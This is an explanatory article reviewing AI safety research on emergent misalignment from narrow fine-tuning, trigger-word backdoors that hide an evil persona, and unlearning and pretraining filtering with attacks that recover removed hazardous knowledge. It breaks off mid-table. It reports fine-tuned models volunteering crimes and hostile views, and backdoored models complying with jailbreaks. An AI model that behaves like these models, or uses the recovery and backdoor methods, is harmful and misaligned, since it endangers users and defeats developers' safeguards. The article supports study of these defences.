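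An attacker can ask many times and compare the answers. With 64 answers per request, this produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3 14B, and for considerably more on some other models. An attacker who could check each part of every answer would have succeeded on 41.7% on the same model. The defence is designed to make that checking require expertise or laboratory work, but the best-resourced attackers are the most likely to have the expertise and the laboratories. A wrong procedure may also be dangerous, and Russinovich says a safe release would need closer control over what the false answers contain.

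The method does not cover fine-tuning by someone who already has correct examples. It also fails if an unprotected copy of the same model is public, so it can't help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

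## Fine-tuning that brings out a villain persona

A model that has lost its refusals still mostly does what its user asks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes a different failure. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then gave it a message from a user who needed money quickly and wanted ten ideas. The model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

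This is an example of emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The user had not asked for anything illegal, so the answer can't be explained by a loss of refusals, which only makes a model obey harmful requests. Emergently misaligned models volunteer harmful advice and hostile views in reply to harmless questions.

Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse, to check that missing refusals and broad misalignment are separate problems. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o after the same training. So a model can lack refusals without being broadly misaligned, and safety training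 did little to prevent the misalignment that fine-tuning caused.

### Insecure code and the reason for asking

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, reports that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of open questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 65% when the questions looked more like coding tasks.

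The 2025 study had two controls, neither of which made the model broadly misaligned. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference came from the apparent intention behind the code. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program suggests malice in a way that giving one to a teacher who asked for it does not.

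Including a legitimate reason in the training data, as the teaching control does, greatly reduces misalignment but doesn't always eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching control and got almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When they added a note about preparing class materials to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code did not show the effect.

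Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that giving the model a reason for writing insecure code can limit the spread of misalignment even when the reason is unflattering. They added a system prompt to every insecure-code example telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, then removed the prompt for testing. The model still wrote insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. A prompt saying that the model's code often had a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not. Tan and colleagues think that when a prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change in general.

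### How OpenAI found the toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause inside GPT-4o. This separate program describes GPT-4o's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a set of 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many are active on one recognisable kind of text. They trained the autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important features to form during pretraining.

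They gave the model 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, selected 1,000 features that had become more active on average, and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction *d* to the activations *h*:

*h* ← *h* + α*d*

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The researchers found ten features that made the original GPT-4o misbehave when strengthened and made misaligned models behave when weakened, without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

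The most powerful of the ten features was the "toxic persona" feature. In an open collection of web text, the passages that activated it most were usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In records of real chats, it was strongly active on jailbreaks that told the model to adopt a persona. Several of the other nine features activated on sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice, and others activated on fiction or first-person stories.

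Strengthening the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also worked as a warning sign, because it became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

The villain persona feature did not control every kind of bad behaviour. Strengthening it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, which a sarcasm feature could produce. Models trained on different bad datasets also misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

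### A quick but incomplete reversal

A little further training on good examples reversed most of the change. Wang and colleagues gave the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code 35 more updates on secure code, using either 120 or 200 examples (the paper gives both figures). Afterwards 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single doubtful case. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

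Dubiński and colleagues found that some hostility can also remain after retraining. They took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and retrained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers, after which it did well on the usual questions. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 0.41% of them were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

The gap was far larger when they mixed good and bad data from the start. With 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but 25.0% with the Python prompt. A developer who didn't know about the code in the training data would have little reason to try that prompt and would probably conclude the model was fine.

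### Tracing the features to web pages

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice made 17% to 35% of its answers misaligned. It also strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for refusal and for identifying as an assistant.

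In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most almost never had this effect. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature associated with claiming to be an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. This fits Lu and colleagues' evidence that models rarely give harmful answers when they stay close to the assistant persona.

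The researchers then searched a million web pages from the open corpus made for Olmo 3 for those that most activated the harmful features. They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and much sarcastic political opinion. The search shows what the features respond to now, but not whether such pages created them, or even whether the four models were trained on those pages.

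Fine-tuning on the pages themselves did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent about a third of the time. GPT-4o mini then wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, with much less incoherence. Questions and answers inspired by random pages produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model, so the villainous content accounted for a large part of the effect, though it had to be in a form that showed how an assistant answers.

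### Harmless facts that add up to a character

The examples in all of these datasets are at least odd or mistaken, so a model might just be learning to give bad answers. A second study by Betley and colleagues, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), used reasonable answers. According to Dubiński and colleagues, its dataset had 90 personal questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Betley and colleagues mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples and gave the 90 questions a distinctive format.

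GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally behaved like ChatGPT, but when a question came in the distinctive format, it took on the character of Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the same data. When asked for their name in that format, the models answered "Hitler" 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the usual open questions were misaligned.

Liking Wagner is harmless and true of millions of people. Only the combination of such facts points to Hitler, and the model has to supply his opinions from what it learned in pretraining. This is the clearest case of a few narrow facts producing a whole persona. But Hitler is among the most written-about people in history, while insecure code doesn't point to anyone in particular, so the result doesn't prove that fine-tuning on insecure code works the same way.

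### Trained characters and later jailbreaks

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, deliberately trained models to have particular characters. They use "character" for a lasting disposition that training gives a model and "persona" for its visible expression, which may depend on the prompt. They call character latent in the statistical sense, because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from behaviour.

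One study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on GPT-5's answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. GPT-5 wrote the answers while playing an evil assistant, a sycophantic one or a "hallucinating" one that confidently made things up. Training on the evil assistant's answers caused much more misalignment than training on wrong advice. It also barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test, whereas training on wrong advice lowered them.

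The comparison exaggerates the difference between character and content. GPT-5's instructions for the evil character called for open malice, which made the resulting data more hostile as well as more consistent in character. Wrong advice also produced almost no misalignment in these models, although Wang and colleagues had found plenty in GPT-4o with the same kind of data.

Su and colleagues next used 100 malicious instructions to test jailbreaks whose framing suited the trained character. They counted an answer as a success only if it gave the user something to act on, such as working code or detailed steps.

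| Trained character | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after | Qwen2.5 14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% → 76% | 0% → 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% → 56% | 0% → 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% → 72% | 0% → 81% |

The same framing thus had almost no effect before the fine-tuning. Training could also hide the character behind a trigger word. After training on 500 evil answers that followed the trigger and 500 good answers without it, the models refused at least 95% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. With the trigger and a suitable jailbreak, attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Llama and 95% on Qwen.

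The effects are large, but the table has no column for models fine-tuned on harmless data, and that kind of fine-tuning can also weaken refusals. The hallucinating character was about as easy to jailbreak as the evil one, so malice can't be the whole explanation. Some of the hallucinating character's detailed instructions may also have been invented. Su and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks activated a direction associated with evil, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

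Makers of games and companion apps fine-tune models to play particular characters. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, made 95 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each trained on a different role. The average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, and models trained on more villainous roles lost more safety. Good-natured roles could also make a model less safe. The model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his jokey manner to justify harmful actions.

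Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of character affects how much safety a model loses, which the amount of training alone would not predict. They measured refusals of harmful requests, so their study doesn't show that the models trained as villains volunteered harmful views.

Their remedy takes the role into account. For each training example, they compare how much the answer's probability rises under a prompt that describes the role and under one that also tells the model to be unsafe. If it rises more under the unsafe prompt, they mark the example as risky, which happens more often for villains. During training, they penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour on risky examples. In tests on ten roles, Llama refused 92.5% of the standard requests with this method and 76.4% with ordinary training, and played its roles about equally well with both.

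### The argument for a persona learned in pretraining

Wang and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues in *The Persona Selection Model*, think that narrow training brings out a character the model already had. Their argument has four premises:

1. In pretraining, the model learned malicious characters, each with traits that tend to go together.
2. The bad examples are more likely to come from one of these characters than from the usual assistant.
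3. Fine-tuning makes the examples more probable partly by giving such a character more weight.
4. The character brings its other traits with it, including on subjects that the examples never mention.

The toxic persona feature adds to the already good evidence that models learn malicious characters in pretraining. The evidence from features is a little one-sided, though, because, as Vetter and colleagues point out, comparing the activity of existing features can't reveal a new feature that formed during fine-tuning.

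The legitimate-purpose control supports the idea that examples carry information about who would write them. A dataset by Tan and colleagues is harder to explain this way. Its assistant merely has unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, yet training on it also made GPT-4.1 misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malice in the answers. People who announce strange tastes online may often be sarcastic or provocative, but nobody has shown this, and an explanation loose enough to cover this dataset risks fitting any result.

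It is less certain that fine-tuning works by giving the character more weight. In support of this explanation, Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each wrong answer and had no villainous text to copy. Some of the resulting models referred in their written reasoning to a "bad boy" persona or to DAN, the character from the early jailbreaks. But Vetter and colleagues found that the features that rose most in training were not generally the ones that caused the most misalignment when strengthened. In two of their four models, weakening the most harmful feature did not repair the model across all three subjects.

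Fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers without making it describe itself as misaligned. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and had each resulting model choose whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of questions when asked each question ten times.

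A villain might lie about being a villain. That would be consistent with the persona explanation, but then a model's description of itself couldn't count as evidence for or against that explanation. The simpler conclusion is that different data brings out different sets of traits, and some of these sets don't form a consistent character.

### A general direction towards bad answers

The main rival explanation doesn't involve stored characters. A model trained on insecure code could learn to write bad code when someone asks for Python, or it could learn to give bad answers in general. The general change may be simpler because the model doesn't have to learn when to apply it. If training tends to find the simpler change, the bad behaviour will spread. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises earlier work suggesting that broad misalignment can be easier to learn than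 a narrow failure. Soligo and colleagues also found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice became misaligned along very similar internal directions.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how general this direction is, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. So no single direction accounts for every case.

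Li and colleagues also reject the idea that emergent misalignment is a switch to an evil persona, and conclude that it is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations, and found that prompts closer to the data got more evil answers after training. The average correlation between distance and how evil the answers were was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no consistent pattern.

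That conclusion goes too far. An evil prompt is present in every conversation, so there is no reason for its effect to fade with distance from a dataset. A character learned from coding examples could easily be stronger in contexts that resemble coding, and Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results as such "conditional personas". For three of the four datasets, the prompts closest to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for an evil answer.

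Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that how strongly a model shows a trait on the subject it was trained on largely predicts how strongly it shows the trait on other subjects, and that this relationship is similar in Qwen and Llama models. Changing the learning rate or training length reduced the spread to other subjects mostly by making the model learn less. But training only the later layers let a model learn the unsafe behaviour with less spread, so narrow and broad misbehaviour are at least partly separable.

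Several of the best-known results are consistent with both a stored character and a general direction. Steering works under either explanation, because a direction might represent a character or just bad answers. The legitimate-purpose control doesn't separate them, since insecure code is a good answer to someone who asked for it. Inoculation doesn't either, because Tan and colleagues used the same method, with no villain involved, to stop a model picking up Spanish from its training data.

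Harmless traits are better evidence of whether fine-tuning has brought out a stored character. Such a character should bring its name, tastes and manner of speaking, which a general tendency towards bad answers should not produce. The Hitler models show these kinds of traits, so a stored character explains them better. For insecure code, researchers would need to find harmless traits that are typical of people who sabotage software but absent from the training data, and check whether the fine-tuned model acquires them.

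A more direct test would be to pretrain two models on data that differs only in how much villainous text it contains, then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If villain personas learned in pretraining cause the effect, the model trained on less of this text should become less misaligned. The two should end up about equally misaligned if fine-tuning instead finds a general direction towards bad answers, provided both models can still distinguish good answers from bad. Vetter and colleagues considered adding or removing such documents during training, but this required more compute than they had.

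## Removing harmful knowledge instead of hiding it

A small amount of fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the harmful knowledge is still in the model. Removing that knowledge would leave much less for a jailbreak or a fine-tuning attack to recover. Researchers have tried editing trained models and filtering harmful documents out of the training data. Filtering has worked better, though how much better is now in dispute.

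### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't help anyone make a virus more dangerous. Refusal training isn't enough, because it targets only the model's tendency to answer.

Unlearning is further training meant to delete particular knowledge from a finished model. The developer collects a "forget set", such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well, such as general biology. Most methods then train the model to minimise a sum:

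total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets its weight. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the forget loss is the ordinary next-token loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set.

Pretraining filtering happens before the model is trained. The developer searches the corpus for documents on the harmful subject and removes them, so the model never learns from them.

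Researchers often say a model has "unlearned" something when it has merely stopped answering. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) objects to this, because the proper target is the forget set's influence on the model and not individual replies. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact standard. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dated from 1949, and every document gave that year. If unlearning has really removed the date, the parameters should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. With θ for the parameters after training, *U* for the unlearning procedure and *Y* for the correct answer, the condition is:

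I(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The standard works only for facts that nobody could guess from more general knowledge.

### How to tell removal from hiding

Nobody can calculate that quantity for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. One is to retrain the model on the forgotten subject and see how quickly its ability returns. A very quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was only hidden. But researchers have no agreed speed that separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, and the retraining may teach the facts again.

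To avoid reteaching the facts they test, Deeb and Roger split the facts the model was trained to forget into two independent groups, retrain the model on one, and test it on the other. Learning the year of one event doesn't help with the year of an unrelated one, so if accuracy rises on the second group, the model must still have had those facts.

Researchers can also look for the answer in the model's activations, for example by training a small classifier, called a probe, to extract it. Finding the answer there is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but failing to find it proves little, because a fact can be in the parameters without showing up in the activations.

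A third way to test for the same knowledge is to ask about it indirectly. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that simply rewording questions, or putting five example questions in the prompt, could raise accuracy on supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Questions that take several steps to answer can also recover the knowledge. For example, a model that no longer names a country's capital might still name the river that runs through that city. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five unlearning methods, such questions generally recovered more of the knowledge than direct ones. According to *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), models that reason in writing can also leave sensitive material in their reasoning when it no longer appears in the final answer.

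### Unlearning on the WMDP benchmark

Most work on unlearning dangerous knowledge uses a test called WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It consists of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself. The paper also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text and is designed to leave them unchanged on other text.

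RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on the 1,273 biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, then tried to recover the knowledge. They compared RMU with another unlearning method, NPO, and with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects.

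| Accuracy on WMDP biology | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the protection | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Best reading from a single layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| After removing a direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 unrelated examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The ten fine-tuning examples came from the retain set, so they did not contain the hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on them still restored almost all of the accuracy that RMU had removed, which was more than it restored after refusal training. RMU did best on the test of internal activity, so a developer who relied on that test alone would have approved the model whose hazardous knowledge was easiest to restore.

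Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 8B. They tried three unlearning methods, retrained each model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. When unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from pretraining. That figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. For a model that originally scored 60% on four-option questions, recovering 88% of that accuracy would mean scoring 52.8%, or about 79% of its original margin above chance. Even that is far more than should be recoverable after a method meant to delete knowledge.

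The researchers also taught a model some invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Unlearning looked more thorough on these than on facts from pretraining, so tests that use freshly taught facts may overstate how well an unlearning method works.

Newer methods have lowered WMDP scores further. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower scores than RMU in both biology and computer security, with slightly better general knowledge. But a low score isn't good evidence that the harmful knowledge has been removed, as RMU's history shows.

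### Selective capability removal in 2026

In November 2026, Proud and Fram, two researchers at the AI company Reflection, published *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a broad test of whether unlearning can protect such models. They wanted a method that would delete one ability, resist attempts to restore it and leave related abilities intact, but none they tried did all three. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as geography, facts about film directors and the programming language Perl, in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

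Researchers trained two copies of Qwen3 8B to refuse questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Both copies refused all 159 test questions. A much weaker model then suggested possible answers, and the researchers measured how strongly the protected models favoured "yes" over "no" for each suggestion. When the right answer was among the suggestions, the protected models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original. The knowledge was still there, but it would not have helped an attacker much, because over all 159 questions the protected models did no better than taking the weaker model's most common suggestion.

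It was difficult to remove the model's knowledge of Perl without damaging its other abilities. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell slowly, then dropped from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Further such runs often damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough Perl. Editing a single layer gave much better control, but eight training examples were then enough to restore at least half of the lost Perl ability.

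The format of the published model can also distort the results. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release a model with 16-bit ones, and this rounding cancels any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a parameter's value. In one very gentle retraining attack, 82% of the recovered Perl ability disappeared in the 16-bit version. Researchers should therefore test the version that people will use. They can't rely on rounding as a defence, because slightly stronger attacks survived it.

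Proud and Fram also tried four ways of finding the parameters or features responsible for a piece of knowledge before editing them, but none clearly beat an untargeted edit. They conclude that unlearning alone can't justify releasing a dangerous open-weight model, and their evidence supports this for current methods. They suspect that unlearning is difficult partly because pretraining spreads related knowledge over the same parameters, which is a reason to intervene earlier.

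### Deep Ignorance

The best-known test of filtering is from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without filtering. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. First, a language model extracted a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, stayed in the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, 8.42% of the corpus.

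They also had to fix the test, because a model can score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, without knowing any biology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and showed no overall loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

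The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with the best post-training defences, which earlier attacks had usually undone within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid the post-training defences but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

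The attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model of this size on this much text takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, nearly 600 times as much GPU time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than compute, since WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous documents would be harder to collect. That difficulty should hinder an amateur more than a government laboratory.

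Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, made models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

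O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. This is a fair reply for single facts, but it is less reassuring for planning, which takes skill as well as facts.

The models were also weak. The researchers stopped increasing the amount of training once the unfiltered model scored above 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and they did not train any model to follow instructions. The results therefore concern factual recall in small models, not the skills that companies worry about when they test their best models.

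### A dispute over slow relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) questions whether the filtered models' resistance came from missing knowledge. It uses the fact that each attention head multiplies numbers from one table of parameters by numbers from another. Multiplying the first table by 8 and dividing the second by 8 leaves the product and the model's answers unchanged. But further training then changes the tables by different relative amounts, which can make the model learn faster or slower.

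They applied this rescaling to two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained each for 293 updates on WMDP biology.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the retraining test, because that model had been trained on all the hazardous documents yet did worst on new questions after the attack. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. Rosati and colleagues also prove that the absence of information alone can't guarantee slow relearning, and they construct an example in which a model with no information about the answers learns them in a single step.

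They also suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering, which is more than their experiment can support. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on new questions, although this gap is uncertain because the three runs varied. Their attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. But rescaling takes an attacker almost no effort, so someone should repeat the long attack with rescaling before a developer relies on the original figures.

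### Larger models and finer filters

The evidence so far suggests that filtering still works as models get larger, even though larger models can learn more from the few documents a filter misses. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, so an article on growing vegetables could lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep the rest.

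After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that larger models tended to lose more when the filter removed viral proteins.

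However, document filtering did much less well under attack. Restoring the largest model's medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. So the large advantage over unlearning that *Deep Ignorance* reported for filtering may not hold for every subject and filter.

A developer can also combine filtering with active suppression. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on a filtered corpus with gradient ascent on text about the unwanted subject. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered model.

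Anthropic's published experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored documents for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, removed the highest-scoring ones and pretrained a model on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model exceeded chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Because the unfiltered model was so close to chance, the result is limited evidence of how filtering would affect a strong model. The researchers left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

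The filtering classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus. When the researchers used it only to recheck documents that a lighter classifier had flagged, the finished model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filtering.

It is hard to know how widely companies use filtering. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying it had filtered harmful content, especially content about hazardous biology, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that large companies reveal very little about what they do.

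### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on labelling billions of documents correctly, and the resulting model can't provide the hazardous knowledge to anyone, including vaccine researchers. Another approach trains the model on the hazardous documents but stores what it learns from them in parameters that the developer can delete.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small share of each layer's parameters for the unwanted subject, biology. Training on documents labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. For documents labelled as something else, the researchers switched those parameters off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled documents could change all the parameters. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

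This method works better than filtering when some labels are missing. Once the reserved parameters start to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology documents mostly change those parameters too. In a test on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, an attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the model's knowledge of biology after either this method or strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. Training with this method took about 6% more computing power to learn everything else equally well.

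A later version, GRAM, adds a separate module for each subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 800 million parameters modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The developer can keep or delete each module, so one training run produced 16 possible models. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and it resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. When half the data had no labels, GRAM removed knowledge better than filtering. It also performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

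A company could use this method to give a vetted laboratory a model with virology knowledge and everyone else a model without it. That would help with claimed roles, because the model would no longer have to decide whether to believe them. But the company would have to check who its customers were, and it could not publish the version with that knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary and says no Claude model uses it. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they could do useful or dangerous work.

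### Can a developer remove a villain?

All of these methods rely on the assumption that someone can identify the documents containing the unwanted knowledge. That is reasonable for a laboratory technique described in a few hundred papers, but a villain's traits are spread through novels, court reports, history books and forum arguments. A model trained without any of these would have little knowledge of people.

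O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, because a model can show a tendency without precise knowledge. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove harmful and toxic text, and found that the models were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning.

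A little toxic text in the pretraining data can even help. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared models pretrained on clean data with models whose data was 10% toxic. Before any correction, more toxic data made a model's output more toxic. But methods for reducing toxicity worked better on the models trained on toxic data, which ended up less toxic than the models trained on clean data. This is probably because a model trained on plenty of abusive text can distinguish it more clearly from other text, so later training can suppress it more precisely.

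A developer can label bad text instead of deleting it. Korbak and colleagues used one such method, conditional training, in their 2023 work on pretraining with human preferences. It puts a special token in front of each piece of text to indicate its quality. When people use the finished model, the developer supplies the token for good text. Chen and colleagues point out that such a model still learns the harmful material, so a jailbreak might bring it out. With an open-weight model, the user could supply the token for bad text.

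Tice and colleagues tested whether stories and articles about AI influence how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models on data that differed only in its text about AI, then asked them to choose between a good action and a bad one in thousands of situations, such as whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers or to itself. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

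| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
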